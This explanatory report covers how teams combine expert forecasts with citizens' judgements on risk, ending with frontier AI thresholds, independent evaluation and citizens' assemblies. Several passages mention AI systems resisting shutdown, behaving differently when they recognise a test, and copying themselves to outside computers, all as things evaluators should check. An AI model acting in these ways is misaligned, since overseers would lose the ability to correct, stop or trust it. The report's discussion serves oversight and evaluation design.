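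The forecasts varied much more within each group than between groups. The experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would advance. An organiser who invites one economist and one AI developer, expecting each to represent their profession, could therefore miss most of the disagreement. Two economists who disagree about the rapid scenario may be more useful to the panel.

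The groups did disagree about policy. Among economists, 71.8 per cent supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4 per cent supported a universal basic income and 13.7 per cent supported a government guarantee of a job. The public favoured retraining too, but also backed the two broader measures. The typical economist and the typical member of the public had forecast the same growth, so their overall view of the economy does not explain the difference. It may come from values, such as how much weight each group gives to security, or from beliefs about what a job guarantee would do. Karger and colleagues asked respondents whether they supported each policy and how they expected it to affect growth and employment. A team that copies this design can check whether people who reject a policy expect it to fail, or expect it to work but dislike it anyway.

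## Combining participants' judgements with expert assessments

Once the expert assessments are in, a team has probabilities from specialists and stories, ratings and votes from participants. Often a minister wants a single piece of advice based on all of it. The quickest way to combine people's answers is pooling, which means calculating one probability from several people's probabilities. Pooling suits only a small part of this material, and even there the choice of formula can determine the result.

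### Two ways to pool a probability

The weighted average multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The weights add up to 1, so for two forecasts the formula is

pooled probability = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

The other common formula uses odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. For two forecasts with equal weight, the geometric mean of odds is

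pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

and dividing the pooled odds by 1 plus the pooled odds turns them back into a probability.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. The equally weighted average of the two forecasts is 1.69 per cent. The geometric mean of their odds (0.0309 and 0.0038) is 0.0109, which corresponds to a probability of 1.07 per cent.

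Suppose a government would pay for an expensive safeguard if the risk were above 1.5 per cent. It would pay if its advisers used the average, but not if they used the geometric mean. Giving the experts three quarters of the weight would raise the average to about 2.3 per cent, while giving the superforecasters three quarters would lower it to about 1 per cent. The two groups were almost equally accurate on the tournament's resolved questions, so their record so far doesn't help to choose between these weights.

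The geometric mean is much more sensitive to very low forecasts than the average is. If the superforecasters' figure had been a hundred times smaller, the average would have fallen only to 1.50 per cent, but the geometric mean to 0.11 per cent. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero. This sensitivity is a serious drawback for extinction risks, because people may give far lower figures when they answer in odds instead of percentages.

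The geometric mean has the advantage of handling new evidence consistently. Suppose an accident persuades both groups to multiply their odds by five. The geometric mean then gives the same result whether a team pools the forecasts before or after this change. The average gives 7.9 per cent if the team pools before the change and 7.6 per cent if it pools afterwards.

The government could not learn from either pooled figure that the groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight, or that much of the gap came from different views of what would happen after very capable AI arrived. The average would have been the same if both groups had said 1.69 per cent. Pooling is still worthwhile within a group whose members answered the same question, because the median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The team can then publish the groups' figures side by side.

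Most of what participants produce cannot go into either formula. If 60 per cent of a panel oppose the licence for the oilseed rape and an expert sees a 2 per cent chance of contamination, the average of 31 per cent is meaningless, because one figure is a share of people and the other is a probability. Scenarios have no probabilities to average. Giving three scenarios a third each would assume that they cover every possible future and are equally likely, which their writers never claimed. People's values can be averaged if they are expressed as weights, like the engineer's and the nurse's weights for releasing an AI system, but nobody holds the values that the averaged weights represent.

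### Facts from experts, values from citizens

Many organisers instead have experts supply the facts and citizens supply the values. Cremer and Kemp's proposal for studying existential risk roughly follows this division of work, which can work well once everyone agrees on the question.

Combining the two is difficult from the start, because framing the question takes both facts and values. *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, a chapter of a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, gives the example of a town with a waste problem. The problem could be described as too much waste, too little recycling or too little space for disposal, and waste haulers usually prefer the last description. An engineer who calculates the risks of three landfill sites has accepted the haulers' description, perhaps without noticing. Even if the figures are correct, they cannot show residents whether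 the town needs a landfill.

California ran into this problem when it ranked environmental risks to set state priorities. Its environmental agency first gave the technical analysis and the discussion of social concerns to separate committees, which were to interact only towards the end. Some participants objected that technical committees working alone might overlook matters such as who bears the risks. The agency redesigned the process so that the committees exchanged ideas earlier, and the analysts then paid more attention to fairness. That led to an open argument about whether fairness belongs in risk analysis, and the governor distanced himself from the findings.

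Experts also make value judgements when they design a scale. In the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, a loss of $100 billion and the deaths of more than a million people both counted as catastrophic. Knowledge of AI does not determine whether the two belong on the same level.

Citizens' values often depend on what they believe about the facts. The European Food Safety Authority surveyed 8,600 people in 24 EU countries about new genomic techniques, a group of recent methods for changing the genes of crops and other organisms. *Participatory versus analytic approaches for understanding risk perceptions* (2023), which compares the work of three European risk agencies, reports that only 36 per cent had heard of them. Fifteen per cent knew that some of these techniques do not add a "foreign" gene, 38 per cent got this wrong and 47 per cent did not know. Someone who opposes all the techniques because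 they believe every one adds a foreign gene might accept some after learning otherwise. A team that records this person's opposition as a value, and adds the experts' facts later, will misrepresent what the person cares about.

The survey represented the population, which a small deliberating panel cannot do. The comparison of the three agencies ends with a call to use both kinds of method. When a team combines judgements, participants should hear the experts' findings before giving their final ratings, and should be able to ask the experts to look into anything missing from those findings.

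The distinction between facts and values is more useful for sorting statements than for sorting people. The statement that pollen travels three kilometres needs evidence, while the judgement that this is too far needs a reason why the distance matters. A spray worker can provide factual evidence and a toxicologist can make a value judgement, as long as the report makes clear which kind of statement each is making.

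### Analysis and deliberation in turn

The National Research Council recommended using both analysis and deliberation at every step: formulating the problem, designing the process, choosing the options and outcomes to study, gathering and interpreting information, and drawing the results together. It rejected the idea that experts should finish their analysis before anyone else begins to deliberate. Officials close each step so that the work can move on, but can reopen it later.

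A negotiation over American drinking water shows how this works. Water suppliers add chlorine to kill microbes, but the chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products that can cause cancer. The National Academies' *Six Cases in Risk Analysis and Characterization*, an appendix to the same report, describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up a committee of 18 people from the interested groups to propose new rules. The makers of chlorine and treatment equipment wanted a seat. The EPA instead put them on a technical working group, where they could contribute what they knew but not vote on the outcome.

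The EPA presented the problem as a trade-off, in which weaker disinfection would mean fewer by-products but more microbes. Some committee members thought suppliers could avoid much of the trade-off by removing the organic matter before adding chlorine. The committee never agreed on which description was right, but it did agree on what a good rule should do, such as protect health, protect vulnerable people and remain affordable, and it used this list to judge the proposals.

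Between November 1992 and June 1993 the committee met eight times. It put questions to the technical group, whose results raised further questions. Three weeks after the first request, the technical group had listed 31 ways to treat water and evaluated ten of them. After seeing the cost per household, the committee asked for the cost to the whole country. The technical group replied that it could not work this out without better data on the quality of untreated water.

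The committee began with 16 policy options and was expected to propose a single rule on by-products, but it proposed three rules. One limited the by-products, one strengthened the treatment of surface water, and one required large suppliers to collect the missing data for a second round of negotiations. Members who wanted strict limits also insisted on provisional limits for the second round, set so low that everyone would have a reason to come back.

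The process depended on everyone staying. The representative of small, mostly rural suppliers left after the others rejected his proposals, and his group appealed directly to Congress. In 1994 the Senate approved amendments that would have eased the burden on small suppliers, but the bill failed for unrelated reasons. A group with political allies can therefore leave a negotiation that is going badly and appeal to them instead. The committee also consisted of organised interests, so ordinary water users had to rely on others to represent them.

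Deliberation can also improve the analysis when the participants are few and prominent. In the late 1980s, the Florida Power Corporation consulted eight well-known community leaders about where to build a coal-fired power station. The leaders wanted the plant to be close to land that people had already disturbed, to preserve untouched areas. The company's experts had not included this criterion in their list. They then rated every possible site on it, and it strongly influenced the choice as the company narrowed 172 areas down to one preferred site and two alternates. Licensing went ahead without opposition. However, the eight leaders were not a cross-section of Florida's population, and a criterion that protects wild land may put the plant closer to people who already live near industry.

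The National Academies also describe a three-step model by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn and his colleagues, who used it to choose sites for waste facilities in Europe. First, interest groups list everything that a decision might affect, and each group can add to the list without the others' consent. Experts then estimate how each option would affect each item, using a group Delphi in which they meet in person and alternate between individual answers and discussion. Finally, panels of randomly chosen citizens watch recorded statements by experts who disagree, so nobody has to merge the experts' opinions first. The panels can ask for more analysis before they recommend a decision.

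All of this takes time, and the National Research Council thought that only a few important decisions justified the full process. It also warned that people who benefit from delay can always ask for one more study. Participants can reduce this danger by agreeing at the start how to end a discussion, for example by majority vote, or by a rule that any two members together can block a proposal.

### Citizens' visions and expert translation

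In Renn's model, organised groups choose what the experts will assess. CIVISTI, an EU-funded project that the Danish Board of Technology coordinated in seven countries, gave this role to ordinary citizens and also brought them back at the end. It had three steps:

1. Panels of citizens described the futures they wanted, several decades ahead.
2. Experts and stakeholders translated these visions into recommendations for research and policy.
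3. The citizens checked whether the recommendations matched their visions, and said which they considered most important.

The weak point is the step where experts translate citizens' visions into recommendations. Suppose a panel imagines villages where farmers do not depend on one seed company. A plant scientist may translate this into public funding for new weedkiller-tolerant varieties, while a lawyer may translate it into a right for farmers to save and replant their seed. If only the scientist takes part, the citizens will see a sensible recommendation about public breeding and may well approve it. They can correct a bad translation, but they are much less likely to notice that a recommendation is missing. The team can help by publishing each vision next to the recommendations it led to, and by listing the visions that led to none.

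CIVISTI's visions also described what people wanted, not what was likely to go wrong. A team assessing a risk would need to add a step in which experts estimate the harms of each recommendation before the citizens give their verdict.

TechEthos, another EU-funded project, began with experts and brought in the public last. *Highlighting key ethical issues determined from scenario creation, expert engagement* (Sahota, 2023) explains that the project team listed trends, picked out those that were both important and uncertain, and wrote three contrasting scenarios for each technology. Experts discussed the ethical problems in the scenarios. Citizens from several European countries then explored the same technologies in science cafés and a game.

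The clearest differences were about climate engineering, which includes attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight:

| Subject | Experts stressed | Citizens stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Social effects | Geopolitical and environmental instability | Human health |
| Technology | Effectiveness and efficiency | Effectiveness and efficiency, but also safety and reliability |
| Economy | Who gains power | Growth and local effects |
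| Law and politics | Fair distribution | Fair distribution, and who is liable for damage |

Safety and reliability had received less attention in both the original scenarios and the experts' comments. That is a large gap for a risk assessment, and it would have stayed in the final report if the project had stopped after the expert stage. The experts may have assumed engineers would deal with safety, or the game may have steered citizens towards it. It is hard to tell because the two groups worked in such different formats. Either way, an assessor now has to explain who would pay if the technology damaged somebody's harvest.

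The experts and the citizens both discussed "techsolutionism", the habit of seeking a technical solution to every problem, though Sahota notes their perspectives on it varied. Lifestyle changes and a move away from consumerism came up as alternatives.

### Deliberative mapping of geoengineering

Citizens and specialists are easier to compare when both groups do the same task. In deliberative mapping, the two groups separately choose criteria, score the same options, and weight their criteria, as in multicriteria mapping. They meet partway through, and the researchers then present both sets of results without merging them.

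Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan (2014), in *Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change*, used the method with 13 citizens from the English county of Norfolk and 12 specialists from universities, industry, government and civil society. Earlier assessments had mostly compared geoengineering proposals with one another. Bellamy and colleagues asked the broader question of how to respond to climate change, so participants also considered ordinary ways to cut emissions. Everyone assessed seven options:

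- voluntary reductions in energy use
- offshore wind power
- a new carbon market
- biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon in soil
- machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air
- stratospheric aerosol injection, which would spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere
- business as usual

Participants could add their own options, and the citizens added nuclear fusion and large-scale tree planting. The citizens came up with 32 criteria and the specialists with 61. Only the citizens had a separate group of criteria for safety, as in TechEthos, and only the specialists had one for politics. The specialists also named 23 principles that could rule out an option.

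The rankings turned out to be remarkably similar. Voluntary energy savings and offshore wind did best in both groups, and aerosol injection and business as usual did worst. The main exception was the specialists from industry, who put air capture first. A report that gave only the rankings would have suggested that citizens and specialists agreed about aerosol injection, but their scores tell a different story:

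| Criterion | Citizens' score | Specialists' score |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | High | Poor or very poor |
| Feasibility | Moderate | Poor or very poor |
| Cost and economy | Moderate | Moderate |
| Environment | Very poor | Poor or very poor |
| Society and ethics | Poor | Poor or very poor |

The citizens mostly thought aerosol injection would cool the planet, but they still disliked it. They worried about changes to the weather, one country acting at another's expense, and people who had never agreed to have particles above them. The specialists, unlike most of the citizens, also doubted that it would work. An experiment showing that the particles cooled the planet reliably would give the specialists a reason to raise their scores, but it would leave most of the citizens' objections in place. An averaged ranking would have hidden this difference from a minister.

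The joint workshop was the weak point, because only two of the 12 specialists could attend, a volcanologist and a manager from a conservation charity. A researcher summarised the views of the other ten. Some citizens became cautiously more favourable to geoengineering after the workshop. Neither specialist had argued for it, but hearing them mention real research made the idea sound less like fantasy. Two other specialists might have left a different impression, so a team that copies the method should set the date of the joint meeting before it recruits anyone.

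The citizens also regretted not having had more time or information, which may have affected the results. The women's group gave the carbon market much lower scores than the men's group did, partly because some of its members feared wars over carbon credits. Bellamy and colleagues suspect that these members misunderstood the idea. A specialist on carbon markets might have cleared this up in a few minutes, or found that the fear had some basis.

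### Indigenous and scientific knowledge

In deliberative mapping, everyone uses the same scoring sheet. This suits people who are comfortable with criteria and numbers, but some communities have their own ways of establishing what is true, which a scoring sheet would leave out. *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance* (Tengö, Brondizio and colleagues, 2014) proposes a "multiple evidence base" for such cases. The paper addresses global assessments of nature, in which scientists often treat Indigenous and local knowledge as raw material to check and absorb.

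The work has three phases. Scientists and the people who hold local knowledge first define the problem together. Each group then contributes what it knows and judges the quality of its evidence by its own methods. A community's methods may include experiments, scrutiny by recognised experts and collective questioning of a claim. Finally, everyone examines the combined evidence, notes where the accounts agree, complement or contradict one another, and decides what to investigate next.

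Participants' and experts' accounts often cover different scales. In studies of wildlife in Canada and New Zealand, hunters contributed longer memories, larger samples and experience of extreme years, while scientists were better at measuring precisely and testing what had caused a change. In northern Sweden, reindeer herders knew how whole landscapes had changed over time, while the scientific studies covered small areas in detail for short periods, so neither account was complete on its own.

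Conflicting accounts are harder to handle. If each group validates only its own evidence, a mistake could survive because nobody outside the group has the standing to challenge it. The isotope measurements in Cumbria were useful because they tested the farmers' suspicions, and later the officials' assurances, with evidence that neither side controlled. Tengö and colleagues leave some room for such outside tests. They want contradictions to remain visible, welcome review by outsiders in both directions, and cite a study in which laboratory trials of traditional fishing poisons were respectful and useful to the community. A reasonable rule would be to test a claim from outside when both groups consider the test fair, and otherwise to report the conflict.

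A 2017 follow-up compares the work to weaving, in which each thread keeps "its integrity" while becoming part of a larger pattern. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Towards solving a key puzzle in the IPBES* (2017) reports that Maria Tengö and her colleagues had divided the work into five tasks: mobilising knowledge, translating it, negotiating over it, synthesising it and applying it. Mobilising knowledge means putting it into a form others can engage with, since much of it exists only in practice or speech.

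In its best-known application, the approach failed at the synthesis stage. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, included Indigenous and local knowledge in its assessment of pollination. But SwedBio's *Synthesise while acknowledging diverging evidence* notes that the people who held this knowledge took no part in producing the Summary for Policy Makers, the short version for governments. Organisers held a dialogue to reconnect the findings with the Indigenous contributors only after the summary had been written. A team with limited money should therefore set some aside to bring participants back when the summary for ministers is being drafted.

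### One expert and the top ten harms

A combined process can look thoroughly participatory even when a single expert makes one of its most important choices. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) examines what lay people thought should be done about the harm that generative AI could cause in the news media. The researchers started with a long list of harms from earlier work, in which people had rated each harm from 1 to 5 on severity, plausibility, magnitude and how far it affected vulnerable groups in particular. To shorten the list, the researchers gave severity a weight of 0.4 and the other measures 0.2 each.

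Weights like these can determine which harms get onto a shortlist. Suppose one harm scores 5 for severity and 3 on every other criterion, and another scores 3 for severity and 4 on every other criterion.

| | Severity weighted 0.4, others 0.2 | All four weighted 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm (5, 3, 3, 3) | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Broader harm (3, 4, 4, 4) | 3.6 | 3.75 |

The severe harm ranks above the broader one under the researchers' weights but below it under equal weights. Giving severity the most weight is reasonable, but it is a value judgement, and here the researchers made it.

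One of the researchers, an expert on policy and regulation, then assessed which of the ranked harms policy could address. As a result, three of the top ten dropped out: changing job roles, clickbait, and a monopoly on political opinion. Three others from the top 20 replaced them: biased or one-sided coverage, a lack of fact-checking, and excessive reliance on AI. An expert is well placed to judge whether a law could reduce clickbait, but that doesn't settle whether people should stop discussing a harm that no law could reduce. Some participants might have concluded that an opinion monopoly that policy couldn't address was a reason not to use the technology.

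Forty lay Americans then read short scenarios about the ten harms and suggested who should do what to prevent them. The researchers merged duplicates and left out ideas that could not become policy, such as families talking about the news together, which left 228 proposals. Another 86 people each judged 14 proposals for each of three harms, rating how far they agreed with each proposal and how urgent it was. The average proposal therefore received about 16 ratings.

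Government was responsible for more of the proposals than anyone else (27 per cent), but for only 10 per cent of those that ranked in the top five for each harm in the second survey. News publishers were responsible for 36 per cent of these top proposals, technology companies for 22 per cent and schools for 18 per cent. Bans and strict limits on AI did badly. Only one person had suggested that companies should ask users for consent before training personalised systems on their data, so a team that chose proposals by how often people suggested them would have discarded this one. In the second survey, it became one of the most popular proposals for its harm, with an average agreement of 6.24 out of 7.

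Barnett and colleagues also tracked disagreement. The proposal that publishers should limit AI in journalism had a high average priority, 2.62 out of 3, but its agreement ratings were unusually spread out. They marked such proposals as contentious in the one-page fact sheets that a language model drafted for policymakers. They also noticed that some popular ideas were impractical or dangerous, such as having governments punish people for spreading false information. They presented the results as material for wider discussion, and stressed that the samples were not representative and that real fact sheets would need much larger ones.

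GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, partly because stories by people tend to mix several harms. Separate harms are easier to rate, but participants then have less chance to notice that one may lead to another, as in the story of the former journalists and the hacked radio station. To keep the expert's role visible, a team could publish the original ranking, mark every harm the expert removed or added, and let participants restore a removed harm if they disagree.

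### A plural and conditional record

However a team divides the work between experts and citizens, it can record the results in a table with a row for each conclusion and the assumptions and values behind it. This presents the conclusions in the plural and conditional form that Stirling recommends.

Here is a record for a panel considering how a company should release a powerful AI system. The first two rows use the real medians from the 2022 tournament. The other three are invented, and two of them belong to the engineer and the nurse who agreed on every score but weighted the criteria differently.

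| Conclusion | Who holds it | Evidence | Assumptions and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has about a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100 | The median AI expert in the tournament | Judgement and written arguments, with no past case to check against | A very capable system might resist a shutdown or use up what people need to survive |
| The chance is about 0.38 per cent | The median superforecaster in the tournament | The same kind of evidence | Killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard, since many people live in remote places |
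| A staged release is better | The engineer | The panel's agreed scores for safety, access and fairness | Avoiding catastrophe has a weight of 0.6. The ranking reverses if a staged release would widen access very slowly |
| An immediate release is better | The nurse | The same scores | Access to the benefits has a weight of 0.6. No plausible speed of staged release changes the ranking |
| The company should not release the system yet | A retired teacher | The expert forecasts above, including the lower one | Nobody may impose a risk of extinction on people who have not agreed to it, however small the risk |

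The record shows which disagreements research could reduce. The forecasters might move closer together if they learned more about how capable systems behave when someone tries to shut them down. But the teacher accepts the superforecasters' estimate and still refuses, so a lower one would make no difference to her. A minister who wants her support has to answer her argument about consent.

Stirling came to favour this kind of advice partly through his work on standards for toxic substances, where expert committees would spend hours negotiating a single interpretation. He thinks they could have accepted their differences, written down the reasons and perhaps reached decisions faster. This is one participant's impression rather than a measured comparison, but it at least answers the common worry that plural advice must paralyse a government. The minister still has to choose among the options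 the committee sets out.

A minister could also abuse the record by quoting the nurse and ignoring everyone else. Stirling argues that a single official conclusion is even easier to manipulate, and that plural advice makes political pressure easier to see. He is probably right where the whole record is public, because the engineer can then point to her own row. Selective quotation remains just as easy if the record stays in a ministry's files.

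A table can also make an isolated opinion look as common as a majority view. The team should add how many experts and how many participants reached each conclusion, and how many changed their minds during the exercise. The team also has to decide which interpretations are reasonable enough to include. When a claim conflicts with a measurement, the team should put the measurement in the same row, so a farmer's belief that all the caesium came from Sellafield would appear next to the isotope ratios.

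The team can also add a row for the pooled estimate of 1.69 per cent, with the formula, the weights and the two forecasts used to calculate it, but would have to enter "nobody" in the column for who holds that estimate.

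## Using the combined assessment in decisions about advanced AI

For the oilseed rape, a minister can read the panel's record and then grant or refuse the licence, but the companies that build advanced AI systems mostly decide for themselves when to release them. They also hold much of the evidence about what the systems can do, and some of it would be dangerous to publish. New systems appear every few months, and the people affected live in every country.

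### Evidence that developers hold

Suppose a panel wants to know whether a new AI system tries to stop people from switching it off. Outsiders can usually test a system only through the company's interface, so the panel would depend on what the company chooses to reveal.

This began to change in September 2026. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised independent evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. This access would let evaluators look inside the companies' most advanced systems instead of only testing them from outside.

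These evaluators could act as expert witnesses for a citizens' panel, if they and the companies agreed to a procedure like this:

1. Before testing starts, the panel writes down its questions, such as how often the system resists a shutdown and whether it behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test.
2. The evaluators answer each question with their results, their confidence in them, and a list of what they could not inspect.
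3. The company can redact an answer but has to mark the gap and give a reason.
4. A specialist with no ties to the company questions the evaluators in front of the panel.

The shutdown question would be a good one to start with, because part of the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters was about what a capable system would do to avoid being switched off.

Landemore and Tang object that the companies hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators use to judge a system. A rival company therefore has little reason to find the results reassuring, and a panel should also be cautious about them. The panel could ask the evaluators to use the panel's own threshold, but it would still depend on the company for access.

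Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions secret from the company. If they send the questions through the company's interface, the company can see them and could train its system to pass. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* (2026) describes a trial that hid the evaluator's questions from Google and Google's model from the evaluator. The trial relied partly on hardware attestation, in which a computer chip provides cryptographic proof of the software it is running. Some things were left unverified, and outsiders still had to trust Google at some points. Even so, a panel could give more weight to a test that the company had not seen in advance.

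### Findings that are dangerous to publish

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 essay, argues against asking an assembly to diagnose a technical incident, because diagnosis has to be quick, requires specialised knowledge and can involve information that is dangerous to make public. For example, an evaluator who discovers that a system can help somebody make a virus more infectious should not explain the method at a public meeting.

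The essay recommends other tasks for an assembly: judging how much risk a society should accept, setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether they acted legitimately. None of these tasks requires knowing how to make a virus. To judge acceptable risk, the assembly needs to know how much more the system helps an attacker than a textbook or search engine would, how sure the evaluators are, and whether any of them disagree.

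A company could also hide something embarrassing by claiming it is too dangerous to share. An outside specialist with access to the full report could sort the redactions into those that protect the public and those that protect the company's business. The panel would then at least know how much had been withheld for each reason.

### Who should set a risk threshold

A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a system should not be built or released. Because the worst harms from AI have no precedent, a threshold for them has to rely on expert estimates.

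The thresholds that AI companies set for themselves mostly describe capabilities, not probabilities. For example, a company may promise extra safeguards once a system could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for this capability more easily than estimate the probability of an attack. But a capability threshold does not show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, or whether the people exposed to that risk would accept it.

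A developer knows its system best, but it earns money from a release while everyone shares the danger. Specialists can estimate the danger, but their expertise is not a basis for deciding how much of it other people should have to bear. A citizens' panel can consider that question but has no power to enforce its answer. The most defensible arrangement is for a panel to recommend a risk threshold, a parliament or regulator to adopt it, and specialists to judge whether a system meets it.

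| What a panel can judge | What specialists have to estimate |
|---|---|
| Which outcomes count as catastrophic | How a system could cause them |
| How much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit | How large the risk and the benefit are |
| Whose estimate should count when specialists disagree | Why their estimates differ |
| What officials may do in an emergency | Whether an emergency has begun |

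The essay on assemblies cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while considering who would bear the burden. This is good evidence that citizens can work with a numerical limit, but weaker evidence that they can choose one, because the government had set the target.

### How the wording changes the threshold

A risk of 0.1 per cent a year sounds small. If the yearly risk is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

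1 − (1 − p)^n

A risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 1 per cent over ten years (1 − 0.999^10) and about 7.7 per cent over a lifetime of 80 years. A panel might accept the yearly figure and reject the lifetime one, although both describe the same danger.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to each system or to all systems together. Suppose companies release 20 powerful systems a year, and each may add a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

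| What the 0.1 per cent applies to | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems together, each year | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Each of 20 new systems a year | 2.0% | 18.1% |

The second row assumes that the systems fail independently. If the only risk came from one flaw they all shared, the total would be lower. But meeting a threshold for each system does not show that the industry as a whole is safe. To keep the total at 0.1 per cent a year, a regulator would have to limit each of the 20 systems to about 0.005 per cent, or 1 in 20,000.

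Comparisons with other industries can help participants understand such numbers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an industrial activity should expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death of no more than 1 in 10,000. A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of human extinction would expose everyone to ten times that risk. It would also threaten everyone at once, which many people would consider worse than the same number of separate deaths.

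The assessment should also quantify the benefits. Suppose an AI system would save a million lives a year through better medicine. With a world population of about eight billion, a 1 in 8,000 yearly chance of extinction would mean a million expected deaths a year. Someone who counts only the expected deaths of people alive today might accept any risk below that. Someone who also counts future generations would want a much lower limit. The retired teacher from the invented panel, who rejects any risk of extinction that people have not agreed to, would still refuse. The panel's report should give these reasons along with the figures.

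A complete question for a panel names the outcome, the period, the systems covered, the source of the estimate and the consequence. For example, "Should the government block a new AI system if the median specialist thinks it would raise the chance of AI killing more than a million people above 0.1 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent in ten years?" The organiser could first give half the discussion groups only the yearly figure and the other half only the ten-year figure, then show everyone both and let them revise their answers. If the two halves still disagreed sharply, the government would have good reason not to treat the average as a settled public view.

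### From a threshold to a test

Specialists then have to turn the panel's threshold into something that evaluators can check. Suppose the panel accepts a 0.01 per cent yearly chance that a system will enable a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Specialists expect 50 people a year to seek the system's help with such an attack, and think each would have a 0.1 per cent chance of success if the system helped. Without safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks is

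50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year

or roughly a 5 per cent yearly chance of an attack. To bring this down to 0.01 per cent, the safeguards may fail in only one case in 500, because 0.05 × 1/500 = 0.0001.

Evaluators could test the safeguards by trying to get round them. If 1,500 independent attempts all failed, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attempt in 500 would succeed, since 0.998^1500 is about 0.05. But if 500 people a year sought help instead of 50, the safeguards would need to be ten times as reliable, and the evaluators would need about 15,000 failed attempts to show it. Real attackers also learn from one another, so their attempts aren't independent. The panel should see these assumptions, because a wrong guess about the number of attackers could matter more than anything the evaluators measure.

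A threshold also needs a rule for what happens when the groups of forecasters disagree. A limit of 1 per cent on the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 would lie between the forecasting tournament's two medians, so development would have to stop under the AI experts' estimate but could continue under the superforecasters'. A panel could decide in advance to require both groups' estimates to be below the threshold, or to use the estimate from the group with the better record on similar questions. If it chooses the rule after the estimates arrive, everyone will already know which rule produces the result they want.

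### The Swiss citizens' assembly on AI

Panels may never discuss a risk threshold unless somebody asks them to. In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 replies. Of the respondents, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery selected 40 of them.

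The weighting corrected some of the bias among volunteers. People with a degree made up 44 per cent of the survey respondents, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the assembly. The weighting could not correct for the nine people in ten who never answered, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put some of them off.

Over two weekends, the participants heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

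In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The participants called for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of their 20 proposals set a level of acceptable risk or a condition for releasing a powerful system. They were free to choose their own issues, so an organiser who needs advice on a threshold has to put the question on the agenda and give participants enough time and evidence to answer it.

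The assembly also shows how hard it is to rule out a sponsor's influence. EPFL's AI Center organised the assembly and co-funded it with a foundation. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, gave the introductory talk, which included Swiss AI initiatives, and spoke again on the second day. One of the proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research, and its examples included EPFL and the Swiss AI model Apertus.

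The participants may well have supported this anyway. In the survey beforehand, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while 10 per cent trusted technology companies to do so. A separate association, Demoscan, designed and ran the process, and participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. However, participants can notice a biased talk more easily than the absence of a speaker who would have argued for spending the money elsewhere.

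On average, the participants also viewed AI more favourably by the end. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or the choice of speakers may have influenced them. When the organisers surveyed the participants, they could also have surveyed the 137 volunteers who did not get a place. If those volunteers' views had not changed, the assembly would have been the likely cause, but isolating the effect of the talks would have required a second assembly with different speakers. An organiser with an interest in the outcome can reduce suspicion by letting someone else choose the speakers and by inviting at least one who opposes the organiser's funding.

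### When models change faster than assemblies

A panel that considers one AI model could easily report after the company has replaced it. The Swiss participants met for only four days, but the organisers needed time to recruit them and published the final report about three months after the last session. The full process used by the American network ECAST takes 18 months to three years.

A standing panel would avoid recruiting from scratch each time. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 representative citizens who would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions (documents that set out the principles an AI system should follow) from a pool drawn partly from AI companies. The long briefing reasonably answers the objection that citizens understand too little about the technology.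 But experts from government and industry would write the training materials, so the members might learn to see the subject as the companies do. The council would also be limited to constitutions that others had written.

Technical knowledge matters less than the objection suggests. Even the AI experts in the forecasting tournament underestimated progress in their own field. A panel member who cannot explain how an AI model works can still ask why the experts were wrong and what they have changed since.

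A panel can also save time by deciding on rules before they are needed. It might agree that officials can suspend a system for 14 days if evaluators find that it has copied itself to outside computers, as long as the officials publish their reasons and the panel reviews the decision afterwards. The officials could then act within hours. A rule about what a system does can also outlast any particular model, although the panel should review it regularly because new systems may cause harm in ways nobody had imagined.

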